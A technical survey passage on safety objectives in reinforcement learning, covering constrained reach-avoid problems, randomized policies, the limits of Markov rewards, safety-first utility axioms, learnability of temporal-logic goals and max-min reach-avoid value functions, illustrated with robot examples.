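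The best policy for a constrained problem can also depend on how often runs start in each place. Suppose half of all runs start where the robot can reach its goal without risk, and half start where it is already sliding and will hit a table 2% of the time whatever it does. A policy can meet a 1% limit on the average collision probability, even though the probability from the second place is above 1%. If more runs started in the second place, no policy could meet the limit. With a fixed penalty, the best action in a state does not depend on where other runs start. A designer who wants the limit to hold from every starting place has to impose a separate limit for each.

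### Computing the lottery

When the transition probabilities are known, Omidi and colleagues find the best policy with a linear program. The variables z give the long-run share of time that the robot spends in each state taking each action. The variables y describe how the robot moves between states before it settles into its long-run behaviour. The constraints make both sets of variables consistent with the transition probabilities and the starting states, and require the robot to spend at least a share 1 − d of its time outside the failure set. The program maximises the share of time spent in the target set. As before, these long-run shares equal the probabilities in reading 3.

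On the ramp with a 9% limit, the solution has z = 0.81 on the mat, 0.09 at the table and 0.10 waiting at the bottom. For trying, y = 9, which here is the expected number of attempts.

The method then builds two stationary policies from the solution. The robot starts with the first and may switch permanently to the second, using one bit to record whether it has switched. Before each action in a state s, it switches with probability z(s) / (z(s) + y(s)), where z(s) and y(s) are totals over the actions in that state. On the ramp, the robot tries under the first policy and waits under the second, so before each attempt it gives up with probability 0.10 / 9.10, or about 1.1%. Over a whole run, it gives up with probability 0.10, arrives with probability 0.81 and collides with probability 0.09, exactly as with the single draw.

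Ávila and Junca had already derived the same linear program using a Lagrangian penalty, but they took a single stationary policy from its solution, and an agent following that policy on the ramp waits forever.

### The right value without the right policy

Paternain and colleagues proved a theorem that seems to contradict all this. For any multiplier λ, the maximum of the Lagrangian is at least the success probability of any policy within the limit. This is because the Lagrangian subtracts λ times a number that is zero or negative for such a policy, which never lowers the policy's value. On the ramp, this upper bound is 0.90 at λ = 0, 0.85 at λ = 5, 0.81 at λ = 9 and 1.08 at λ = 12. The lottery achieves the lowest bound, 0.81.

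The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best achievable value. Paternain and colleagues show that it is zero for discounted problems if the rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every limit with some margin. The proof uses the fact that the value of a mixture of policies is the weighted average of their values. They also show that using a neural network adds only a small gap if the network can approximate every policy closely.

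In one test, an agent can cross a river by a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one, and has to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. It learns to use the safe bridge. The best policy would take the short bridge in 1% of runs, but always using the safe one is only slightly worse.

A zero gap means that the method finds the best achievable value and the corresponding penalty, but maximising the return under that penalty may not give the right policy. On the ramp, the right penalty is 9, and every policy has the same return under it. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the assumption that maximising this return is enough to find the right policy, and compares it to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays uniformly at random, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only playing uniformly at random can't be exploited.

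*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), from the same four researchers as the 2019 theorem, makes the same point. It proves that every policy that is optimal under the limits also maximises the return at the best multipliers, but a policy that maximises that return may not be optimal under the limits. In its example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in a third region. If it chooses between its two available moves with a coin toss at every step, it meets both requirements exactly. With fixed weights, either every policy that maximises the return neglects at least one region, or all policies earn the same return.

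The Lagrangian method's updates therefore need not settle on a good policy. Suppose the program computes the ramp's collision probabilities exactly. While the penalty is below 9, the robot always tries, its collision rate is 10%, and each update raises the penalty by 0.01η. Once the penalty passes 9, the robot never tries, and each update lowers the penalty by 0.09η. The robot always tries during about 90% of the updates and never tries during the other 10%, so the average over training matches the lottery. But whenever training stops, the designer has only one of the two policies.

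Szepesvári traces such oscillation to the relative speed of the updates. In almost all the papers he knew, the penalty changes slowly and the policy quickly. Reversing the speeds made the policy settle at the right random mixture in a test with one state and two actions, although he had not seen a complete analysis. The reversal would not help on the ramp if the program searched only stationary policies, because none of them is any good there.

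Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep updating the multipliers after training. They treat the multipliers as part of the state and train one policy to act well for every value. As the robot runs, the multipliers track how far it has fallen short of each requirement, and a large shortfall changes its behaviour. They prove that, over a long enough run, the robot meets all its requirements and comes close to the best possible reward. In a simulation with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs met the requirements.

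Their guarantee concerns a single endless run, but an operator could apply the same idea over many trips up the ramp. A collision would raise the penalty by 0.91η, and a trip without one would lower it by 0.09η. After a collision that pushed the penalty above 9, the robot would skip up to about ten trips. In the long run, it would attempt 90% of trips and collide on 9%, without deciding at random which trips to attempt.

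### Is a limit better than a weight?

One objection is that a limit is as arbitrary as a weight. Nothing in the mathematics favours 1% over 2%, and each limit implies an exchange rate. On the ramp, raising the limit by one percentage point raises the success probability by nine points, so a designer who sets the limit at 9% gives up nine arrivals for each collision prevented. If a collision is only as bad as two missed arrivals, the robot should always try the ramp. A designer who knows this exchange rate should use a penalty and does not need lotteries.

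But designers often do not know the rate, and a limit is easier to state and check. An operator can compare it with accident records, and it means the same thing when the floor gets more slippery or the robot's control interval changes. The matching penalty changes from 9 on the original ramp to 99 if only one completed run in a hundred ends at the table. A limit may also come from a regulator or an insurer, and then the designer cannot trade it away.

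Under a limit, all collision rates below the threshold also count as equally good. A robot that could avoid every collision by accepting a slightly lower success probability will instead collide as often as the limit allows. An easy way to reduce this effect is to keep the limit and add a modest collision penalty to the objective. On the ramp, the lottery remains optimal for any added penalty below 9.

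The problem is worse when the objective is to minimize cost, as in reading 5, because a failed run can have a low cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) simulates a delivery robot that has to save battery power and arrive safely at least 60% of the time. The standard method lets the robot give up on some deliveries, which uses little energy, and take a long, safe route on the rest. The paper changes the objective to count only the cost of successful runs, because energy saved in a crash has no value. The average cost of a successful delivery then falls from 21.8 to 19.7. Failed runs may use more energy under this objective, and the program has to track the cost so far as part of the state.

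The lottery is the hardest part to defend. A passenger whose robot draws "try" faces a 10% risk of collision, not 9%, and the robot could calculate this before setting off. Another passenger is left at the bottom of the ramp only because of the draw. Szepesvári says that randomisation raises problems of accountability and explanation in applications such as automated driving. Carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers would make the decisions reproducible, but would not solve either problem.

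For a fleet, the limit can be defended because it concerns totals. Of a thousand robots at the ramp, about 810 arrive and 90 collide, and an operator responsible for the fleet may care only about those totals. This defence offers little reassurance to someone who makes the trip once.

A robot that can count its attempts can do nearly as well without a lottery. If it gives up after 21 attempts, it arrives with probability 80.2% and collides with probability 8.9%. This rule treats every passenger the same, and the operator can explain it. If the count were part of the state, a penalty for the 22nd attempt could make this policy optimal, but the designer would need to know the ramp's probabilities to set its size. The rule is still odd, because the 22nd attempt is no more dangerous than the first. A robot that made a new plan after 21 failures, with a fresh 9% limit, would start trying again.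 The limit therefore has to cover the whole run, including the risks the robot has already taken.

Ruling out randomized policies can also make the calculation harder. Eugene Feinberg showed, as Szepesvári explains, that checking whether any deterministic stationary policy satisfies a set of limits is NP-hard. The check is trivial on the ramp, where there are only two such policies, but the designer still has to decide whether a 90% chance of arriving is worth a 10% risk of collision.

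## Theorems on which tasks a Markov reward can express

On the ramp, no collision penalty gives the robot the right behaviour. Whether another Markov reward would work depends on how many policies it has to rank correctly. Every deterministic stationary policy is optimal under some reward, such as one that penalises each departure from it. But if the reward also has to rank all the other policies correctly, none exists for almost any task with more than one objective. Most designers need something between these two extremes.

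### Sets of acceptable policies

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who uses rewards to convey a task to a learning agent. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if exactly those policies are optimal under it. It expresses a ranking if the returns of the policies or trajectories fall in the same order. The environment is finite, its discount factor is fixed, and the policies are deterministic and stationary.

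One small example shows that each of the three kinds of task includes one that no Markov reward can express. The same two actions are available in two states, and the agent should choose a different action in each state. (The example is named after XOR, or "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.) Two policies do this. If a Markov reward makes both optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the two policies that choose the same action in both states are also optimal.

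An ordinary reach-avoid task can have the same problem as this artificial one. Suppose half of all runs start at the door and half at the window. From either place, the robot can drive to the mat or to the other place in one step. Nothing else is random and there are no obstacles, so under reading 1 (guaranteed success) all policies that always reach the mat are equally good.

| At the door | At the window | Arrives | Return with a bonus of 1, γ = 0.99 |
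|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the mat | Drive to the mat | always | 1 |
| Drive to the mat | Cross | always | 0.995 |
| Cross | Drive to the mat | always | 0.995 |
| Cross | Cross | never | 0 |

If some discounted Markov reward made the first three policies optimal, crossing would be an optimal action at the window, because the second policy crosses there, and at the door, because the third does. Under a discounted sum, a policy that takes an optimal action in every state is itself optimal. The policy that shuttles the robot between door and window forever would therefore also be optimal, so no discounted Markov reward expresses this set.

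Without a discount, a bonus of 1 does express the task, with returns of 1, 1, 1 and 0. But a policy can then take an optimal action at every step and still not be optimal, as with the robot that could wait for ever between two tables. The designer can also settle for a weaker standard, which Abel and colleagues call the range version. Acceptable policies may then have different returns, as long as each scores higher than every unacceptable one. The discounted bonus in the table meets this standard. It always does when there is a single starting place and no randomness, because every success scores above zero and every failure scores zero. The theorem therefore restricts the designer very little under reading 1.

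### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues also give a method for finding a reward in a known environment. For each policy, the method computes how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies. Requiring one policy to beat another by at least ε is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a linear program can look for the rewards that maximize ε. If the largest ε is zero, no Markov reward expresses the task.

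For a set of acceptable policies, the program only has to compare each of them with the policies that differ from an acceptable policy in exactly one state, which Abel and colleagues call the fringe. An agent can improve any bad policy by changing the action in one state at a time until the policy is optimal. It has to pass through the fringe on the way, so a policy further out scores no higher than some policy on the fringe. The calculation takes polynomial time if rewards can be any number, but a version that allows only finitely many reward values is NP-hard.

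Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, using small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward that expressed them, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These results are hard to apply to reach-avoid tasks because policies that all get a robot safely to a mat have more in common than policies drawn at random.

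### The fire and the flag

Abel and colleagues tried the method on a well-known textbook grid, four cells wide and three high, with one cell walled off. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach a flag without entering a fire. On 35% of steps it moves at right angles to the direction it chose. The usual reward is +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire.

The designer in this experiment accepts only two extremely cautious policies. Next to the fire, both choose actions that cannot lead into it and rely on slips to make progress. Abel and colleagues computed a reward for these policies, then trained agents with it and with the usual reward, 50 times each, for 250 episodes of ten steps. Agents trained with the computed reward quickly learned one of the two policies. Those trained with the usual reward learned policies that stayed slightly further from the cautious ones on average,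 which Abel and colleagues attribute to that reward favouring other behaviour. They add that neither kind of policy is necessarily better, since the two rewards express different objectives.

For a reach-avoid task, though, one kind is better. In the textbook layout, the flag is in the top right corner with the fire directly below it, and a single open cell separates the fire from the wall. If an agent in that cell heads up towards the flag's row, it slips into the fire 17.5% of the time. If it heads into the wall instead, it can't enter the fire, and it leaves the cell on 35% of steps, half the time upwards. A cautious agent with unlimited time can therefore reach the flag with certainty, and reading 2 (highest reach-avoid probability) requires this.

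Without a discount or time limit, the usual reward requires the same, because only an agent that always reaches the flag has an expected return of 1. The values +1 and −1 therefore don't cause the problem. The discount is a more likely cause, because it lowers the return from waiting for a lucky slip, and the ten-step episodes may have contributed. The computed reward avoids the problem, but the designer had to know the transition probabilities and the two policies to compute it.

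### One reward for several environments

A designer who doesn't know the floor needs a reward that works on many floors. Given a finite list of environments, the linear program can combine their constraints and find a common reward if one exists. But Abel and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.7) that even when some reward expresses a task in each environment separately, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them.

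The proof uses two places and two actions. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other place. In the second, the effects are swapped. The agent should always take action 1 in place 1 and action 2 in place 2. In the first environment, it then ends up staying in place 1, so place 1 needs the higher reward. In the second, it ends up staying in place 2, so place 2 needs the higher reward.

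This proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that also depend on the action, but their example isn't one of them, because a reward of 1 for each correct action works in both environments. The theorem also keeps the acceptable policies the same while the environment changes, whereas in a reach-avoid task the goal stays the same and the right policy changes with the floor.

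A theorem by Alur and colleagues fits that situation better. They show that no discounted reward is portable, even if the agent only has to reach a target and has nothing to avoid. Suppose the robot can either drive straight to the mat or enter a side room whose only exit leads to the mat. If the exit is permanently locked, the reward has to favour driving straight by some margin. If instead the exit opens with a tiny probability at each step, a robot in the side room will certainly get out eventually, but so late that its discounted return is almost the same as with the exit locked. If the straight route also very rarely fails, the side room is the better choice under reading 2, but the reward still favours the straight route.

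With a bonus of 1, γ = 0.99 and an exit that opens once in 10,000 steps on average, entering the side room has a value of about 0.01. The robot would therefore drive straight even if driving straight failed on 98% of trips. Letting the reward depend on the whole history doesn't help, because the theorem covers those rewards too. The problem goes away if the discount is removed, since the undiscounted bonus expresses the task exactly on every floor.

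### Ranking every policy

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, treat a task as a ranking of all stationary policies, including stochastic ones, rather than specifying only the optimal policy, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. They study tasks that use some rule to combine several discounted rewards, such as one for collisions and one for arrival.

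Skalse and Abate's main theorem is that if any single Markov reward produces the required ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. So a designer who has shown that no weights work doesn't need to look for a more complicated formula. Skalse and Abate compare this result to the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

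One corollary covers lexicographic rankings such as reading 4 (safest first, then fastest). No single reward can express such a ranking unless the rewards involved are trivial, equivalent or opposite. To see why, suppose that in the room with five behaviours the bonus is 2,000, the step cost is 1, there is no collision penalty or discount, and failed runs last as long as successful ones.

| Behaviour | Arrives safely | Expected return |
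|---|---|---|
| Along the wall, briskly | 97% | 1,905 |
| Briskly along the wall on nine trips in ten, through the gap on the tenth | 96.8% | 1,902.5 |
| Along the wall, slowly | 97% | 1,895 |
| Through the gap | 95% | 1,880 |

The reward ranks the three unmixed behaviours as reading 4 does. But it scores the mixture above the slow wall route, although the mixture should rank lower because it arrives less often. A larger bonus reduces the range of misranked mixtures but does not eliminate it. With a bonus of a million step costs, a robot that takes the gap once in 3,000 trips still scores higher than one that always takes the slow route. For any finite rewards, taking the gap on a small enough share of trips lowers the expected reward by less than taking ten extra steps on every trip.

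A second corollary covers constrained rankings, which put every policy within a limit above every policy outside it. Under reading 3 (a collision limit), policies within the limit are ranked by how often they arrive, and the others by how rarely they collide. Suppose the limit is 1% and a robot takes the brisk wall route on one trip in three and the cautious route on the rest. It just meets the limit and ranks above a robot that is always cautious. If it takes the wall route slightly more often, it ranks below a robot that never leaves the door. An expected return can't drop suddenly in this way, because it changes linearly with the share of trips on the wall route. Reading 5 (lowest cost with a required probability of success) has the same structure, with success in place of collisions and cost in place of arrival.

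However, if every run ends on the mat or in a collision, and nothing is discounted, the rewards for arriving and for avoiding collisions are equivalent, so either is enough. The limit also makes no difference if all policies meet it. The corollaries concern discounted sums, while the readings concern probabilities, but the two examples here work without a discount.

Requiring a reward to match the whole ranking is strict, because one misordered pair of policies is enough to fail, even if no learning program would ever compare the two. In the table above, the best policy is the right one, and a designer might reasonably ignore how the rest are ordered. Skalse and Abate note that if a task is a single deterministic stationary policy, some Markov reward always expresses it. In a finite environment, readings 1, 2 and 4 each have an optimal policy of this kind, so the difficulty for them is finding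 the reward without already knowing the policy. Reading 3 may have no such policy. On the ramp, for example, its best policy is a lottery. Reading 5 may also lack one when outcomes are random.

### What the axioms of expected utility require

These results relate to the reward hypothesis, a broader claim by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out which preferences satisfy the hypothesis, but neither confirm nor refute it. They start from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s.

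In that theory, a person compares lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and there are four axioms for these comparisons. The person can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C (transitivity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better (independence). If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity). Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when they rank lotteries by the expected value of some number assigned to each outcome.

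To see what continuity demands, take a fast arrival after 20 steps, a slow arrival after 45 steps and a crash after 20 steps. With a bonus and a collision penalty of 1 each and a step cost of 0.01, they are worth 0.8, 0.55 and −1.2. A lottery with an 87.5% chance of the fast arrival and a 12.5% chance of the crash is worth

0.875 × 0.8 − 0.125 × 1.2 = 0.55,

exactly as much as the slow arrival.

Someone who puts safety first also prefers the fast arrival to the slow one and the slow one to the crash. But any chance of a crash makes the lottery worse than the slow arrival. If that chance is zero, the lottery is the fast arrival, which is better. No probability of a crash makes the lottery and the slow arrival equally good, so the preference violates continuity. Therefore no single reward can represent reading 4 by its expected sum, even a reward that depends on the whole history.

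Reading 2 does not have this problem. It counts both arrivals as 1 and the crash as 0, so the fast arrival on its own is exactly as good as the slow one. More generally, reading 2 satisfies all four axioms because it ranks policies by the expected value of a number that is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Bowling and colleagues show that constrained objectives can violate both continuity and independence. With a 1% collision limit in the room, the cautious behaviour ranks above the brisk wall route, which collides on 3% of trips. If an operator cancels three in four trips at random, the cautious robot arrives on 22.5% of all trips. The brisk one arrives on 24.25% and collides on 0.75%, which is within the limit, so it now ranks higher. This violates independence because the ranking reverses even though both robots have the same share of trips cancelled.

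A collision limit can still be rational for an operator who cares about totals, but the expected value of a single number can't represent that preference.

The four axioms give one number for each whole run. To break this number down into Markov rewards, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, add an axiom they call memorylessness, under which past events don't affect how the agent compares possible futures. The value of a run then has the form

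value = r(first step) + m(first step) × value of the rest,

where each transition has its own reward r and positive multiplier m. A plain sum, with every multiplier equal to 1, requires a stronger axiom. Silviu Pitis had already argued in 2019, as Bowling and colleagues recount, that a fixed discount factor cannot capture every rational preference, and had given axioms for one that varies with the state and action.

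Bowling and colleagues replace memorylessness with an axiom that covers sums, discounted sums and averages. Under this axiom, placing the same transition before two possible futures must multiply the difference in their values by a factor γ from 0 to 1, which may depend on the transition. A Markov reward with this variable discount can represent preferences if and only if they satisfy this axiom and the other four. The XOR task violates the axiom because the first action reverses which second action is better, and multiplying a difference by a factor of 0 or more cannot reverse it. Abel and colleagues later showed that adding information to the state can let a Markov reward express this task, much as a yes-or-no record of past collisions does for reach-avoid tasks.

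A variable discount can also handle the order condition. The discount γ is 0 on a step into a table or onto the mat and 1 on every other step, and the reward is 1 for reaching the mat. If the robot hits a table and then reaches the mat, the zero discount removes the later reward from the return. The return is the same as if the episode had ended at the table, but the robot can keep moving. Reading 2 therefore satisfies all five axioms.

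### Two numbers instead of one

If continuity is the only axiom that safety-first preferences violate, a designer can drop it and keep the rest. Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms rank lotteries by a list of expected values, compared lexicographically. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to sequences of decisions. Because Hausner's theorem doesn't fix the length of the list, the paper adds a "Safety First" axiom, which states that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. If preferences among the other outcomes are continuous, the list needs only two expected values.

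Reading 4 fits this framework. For each state, let P be the probability of success and L the expected number of steps, counting failed runs as zero. Arriving on the next step gives P = 1 and L = 1, and a collision gives P = 0 and L = 0. Adding one ordinary step at the start of a run changes the pair as follows:

(P, L) → (P, L + P).

The step adds only P to L because it counts only in the share of runs that go on to succeed. The robot prefers the higher P and, in a tie, the lower L. If it can wait in place, waiting leaves P unchanged but increases L, so the robot has a reason not to wait forever.

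In the general theorem, each transition has a vector of rewards and a matrix in place of the discount factor. Earlier work usually assumed that the value of each entry in the vector depends only on that entry's own future values. Shakerinava and colleagues also let it depend on an entry that comes before it in the vector, as L depends on P here. This dependence keeps the steps of failed runs out of the tie-break, which a sum with a very large goal bonus fails to do. They also show that optimal policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward, while optimal policies for constrained problems do not.

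The main objection is that safety-first preferences are too extreme. As Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge, any gain in the first number, however small, outweighs a large gain in the second. A learning program also has to estimate P from experience, and two estimates are almost never equal, so noise in P could decide most choices before speed mattered. An algorithm by Wray and colleagues (2015) therefore allows some slack in each objective. But with a slack of two percentage points, the robot in the room would go through the gap, which is the fastest route and only two points less likely to succeed than the wall route. Allowing slack means the designer is again trading safety for speed, although the amount is now easy to see.

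### Learning to avoid until reaching

Reading 2 has an exact reward and satisfies every axiom, but a robot may still be unable to learn it. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) study tasks written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Its operators include "always", "eventually" and "until", so the reach-avoid event can be written as "not in the failure set until in the target set".

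As the example of the rarely opening gate showed, the amount of experience a program needs can depend on transition probabilities that aren't given to it. Yang and colleagues study when a program can instead be guaranteed to learn from a number of samples that doesn't depend on those probabilities. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program finds a policy whose probability of success is within ε of the best possible. They prove that a task allows this guarantee exactly when the success or failure of every run is decided within some fixed number of steps. "Avoid until reach" does not qualify. An arrival or a collision decides the outcome immediately, but a run with neither after a million steps might still succeed.

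The argument uses two environments that look the same until a rare event occurs. Suppose a robot is stuck on a patch of ice and can steer left or right. Either action nearly always leaves it where it is. In one room, each attempt to steer left has probability p of sliding it onto the mat, and each attempt to steer right has the same probability of sliding it into a table. In the other room, the directions are reversed. In either room, a robot that keeps steering toward the mat is certain to reach it eventually, and one that keeps steering toward the table is certain to hit it.

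Until the robot has slid off the ice at least once, it can only guess which room it is in. After N attempts, it has seen no slide with probability (1 − p)^N, and it then guesses wrong half the time in at least one of the rooms. To keep the probability of a wrong answer below δ, it needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 10% and p = 0.1%, this is 1,609 attempts. Since the robot doesn't know p, it can't tell when it has made enough attempts. Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on an environment like this one, with p between 10% and 0.1%. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

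If the robot instead has to arrive within 100 steps, every run is decided by then, and the theorem guarantees that a program can learn the task. Rare events are still just as hard to find, but they matter less. When p is one in a million, steering the right way succeeds in only about 0.01% of runs, so guessing wrong barely lowers the robot's chance of success. The time limit also changes the task, because a robot whose safe route takes 150 steps has to take a riskier one.

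It also helps to know that every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.1%. Then, if the robot never slides in about 4,600 attempts at an action, the designer can conclude with 99% confidence that the action never moves it. A designer may know such a minimum for a simulated grid but is unlikely to know one for a real floor. Without randomness, as in reading 1, every outcome that can happen has probability 1, so trying each action once in each state is enough. The designer could also use a program that reports how far its policy might be from the best one, although in the worst case it can only report that the policy might be as bad as possible.

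Alur and colleagues trace the difficulty to a lack of robustness. A task is robust if a policy that is optimal for slightly wrong transition probabilities is still nearly optimal for the true ones. Discounted sums are robust, but "never enter the failure set" is not. Suppose the robot has to park for good in one of two places on a slope. One is safe, and in the other it has a one-in-a-billion chance per step of sliding into a table. A robot parked in the second place will eventually collide with probability one, yet estimates accurate to eight decimal places might not distinguish the two places. Alur and colleagues prove that no step-by-step translation of "never enter the failure set" into a discounted reward can guarantee that nearly optimal policies for the reward are also nearly optimal for the task. The collision limit of reading 3 has the same problem, because it applies to the probability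 of ever colliding.

A designer can usually state a time limit that the robot already has, because real robots don't stay parked for a billion steps. With a two-hour battery and ten actions per second, the limit is 72,000 steps. An event with a one-in-a-million probability per step then happens in at most about 7% of runs, so a designer who accepts a policy within ten percentage points of the best one can ignore it.

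## Objectives that are not sums, and how they compare in experiments

A robot that steers past nineteen tables and hits the twentieth has failed. A sum of rewards lets good moments make up for bad ones unless the designer prevents it, for instance by ending the run at a collision. The max-min objective scores a run by its worst moment before arrival, so nothing can make up for a collision. Control theorists developed it for reading 1 (guaranteed success under known dynamics), and later work extends it to reading 5 (lowest cost among policies that succeed).

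### Margins instead of rewards

The designer supplies two functions of the state, called margins. The target margin l(s) is zero or negative inside the target set and positive outside it. The failure margin g(s) is positive inside the failure set and zero or negative elsewhere. Lower values are better for both. Distances are a natural choice for both margins. In the room, l can be the distance to the edge of the mat, with a minus sign once the robot is on it, and g can be minus the distance to the nearest table.

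The score of a run is then

min over t of max{ l(s_t), g(s₀), g(s₁), …, g(s_t) }.

The maximum at step t is zero or negative only if the robot is on the mat at that step and has not yet collided. The score is the lowest of these maxima, so it is zero or negative exactly when the reach-avoid event occurs. Here is a run of five time steps, with margins in metres.

| Step | Target margin | Failure margin | Worst failure margin so far | Larger of target margin and worst so far |
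|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The score is −0.1 because the robot arrives and comes no closer than 10 cm to a table. If the robot had overlapped the table by 5 cm at step 2, the fourth column would show at least 0.05 from then on, and the score could not fall below 0.05 whatever the robot did afterwards.

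The value V(s) is the lowest score that the robot can achieve from state s. Hsu and colleagues show that it satisfies its own Bellman equation:

V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), lowest V(s′) over the actions } }.

The robot can either count its current position as the arrival or carry on, whichever is better, but the result can't be better than the current failure margin. In the example, suppose the robot stays on the mat after step 4, which gives that state a value of −0.2. Working backwards, we get max{−0.4, min{0.3, −0.2}} = −0.2 for step 3 and max{−0.1, min{0.8, −0.2}} = −0.1 for step 2. Steps 1 and 0 also have the value −0.1.

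Unlike a Markov reward, this equation handles collisions correctly even if the robot keeps moving and nothing records the collision. Because the failure margin is positive at the collision, no earlier state on that path can have a negative value. A sum of rewards can also handle collisions correctly if its discount factor drops to zero when one occurs.

The score also ranks successful runs by clearance, which reading 1 does not require. It does not depend on time, so if the robot waited a thousand steps after step 1, the score would still be −0.1. If every route to the mat has one tight spot with 10 cm of clearance, staying more than 10 cm from the tables before that spot does not improve the score.

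### A discount that errs towards caution

Like the equation for the undiscounted sum, this Bellman equation can have false solutions. Suppose a fence cuts the robot off from the mat, and the robot can only wait, 2 m from the mat and 0.8 m from a table. The equation becomes V = max{−0.8, min{2, V}}, and every number from −0.8 to 2 satisfies it. The true value is 2, but a program that starts with an estimate of −0.5 will keep that estimate and wrongly predict success.

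Hsu and colleagues therefore add a discount:

V(s) = (1 − γ) × max{ l(s), g(s) } + γ × max{ g(s), min{ l(s), lowest V(s′) } }.

If γ is the probability that the run continues, the first term covers the case where the run stops now and only the present state counts. For the robot behind the fence, each update with γ = 0.99 moves the estimate 1% of the way towards 2. The update is a contraction, so a program that stores a separate estimate for every state and action converges to the correct discounted values, given enough exploration.

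The discount changes the values of the five-step run as follows.

| Step | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | −0.055 | 0.318 |
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.076 | 0.131 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.091 | −0.010 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.195 | −0.150 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

At step 3 with γ = 0.9, the value is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.15. At step 0 the same discount gives a positive value, which wrongly predicts failure. Hsu and colleagues prove that this is the only kind of error possible, because a negative discounted value guarantees that success is possible from that state. Under mild conditions, the set of states with negative values grows to fill the whole reach-avoid set as γ approaches 1.

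However, the robot may choose badly where the discounted value is positive. Suppose it can also take a shortcut on which it overlaps a table by 1 cm at step 1, when it is 1 m from the mat, and reaches the mat at step 2. With γ = 0.9, the shortcut has a value of 0.298 from the start, which is slightly lower and therefore better than the safe route's 0.318, so the robot takes the shortcut and collides. With γ = 0.99, the shortcut's value is 0.040 and the safe route's is −0.055, so the robot takes the safe route.

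Multiplying all failure margins by ten also corrects the choice at γ = 0.9, since the shortcut then scores 0.371 and the safe run 0.281. Rescaling a margin never changes which runs succeed when there is no discount, but with a discount the scale of the failure margin acts rather like a collision penalty, so the designer must again choose a weight.

### The first comparison with a summed reward

In 2021, Hsu and colleagues trained policies to steer a point that drifts upwards at constant speed and can only turn left, turn right or go straight. The point has to enter a target box without touching any of three obstacles or leaving its rectangular area. They used the same kind of neural network and 400,000 training updates for both objectives, and reported results from 50 training runs, each tested from 1,281 starting positions.

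The summed reward was 1 in the target set and minus a penalty in the failure set. With a penalty of 1, the point learned to succeed from most of the right starting positions, though it often passed close to the obstacles. With a penalty of 0.1, it learned much more slowly than with the max-min objective. The max-min objective also ended with a higher success rate than the sum with a penalty of 1.

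The poor result with the small penalty isn't surprising. A run ended only when the point left the area, so the point could pass through an obstacle and still collect the bonus.

Next, they put two thin obstacles in front of the target. The summed reward now produced correct behaviour only from positions near the target. When they also ended training runs at a collision, the point did better from the sides but still hit the obstacles from the middle. The max-min objective produced the right outcome almost everywhere. They conclude that a summed reward is only a proxy for the task, while the max-min objective encodes it exactly.

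That conclusion doesn't explain the last failure. Nothing in this room is random, so when a collision ends the run and the penalty is no larger than the bonus, every success scores higher than every failure. The policy that maximizes the sum is therefore correct, but the program failed to find it. They also suggest a problem with learning, in which the value changes so abruptly at the top edge of the obstacles that information about the target hardly reaches the region below.

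The two programs also had different discount factors, 0.95 for the sum and 0.9999 for the max-min objective. A bonus 50 steps away keeps less than 8% of its weight at 0.95 and more than 99% at 0.9999. The max-min program received distances at every step, while the sum program received a signal only in the target or failure set. Either difference could account for much of the result. In other experiments with the max-min objective, learning was extremely slow when the discount factor started at 0.99, so training began at 0.8 and the factor was raised gradually.

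The guarantee of caution applies to exact values, and a neural network only estimates them. A false success is a state from which the network predicts success but the learned policy fails. The false-success rate was 20% for a simulated lunar lander that has to fly to a target region without touching the ground or the screen's edges, 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars, and 23.3% in a game where one car chases another.

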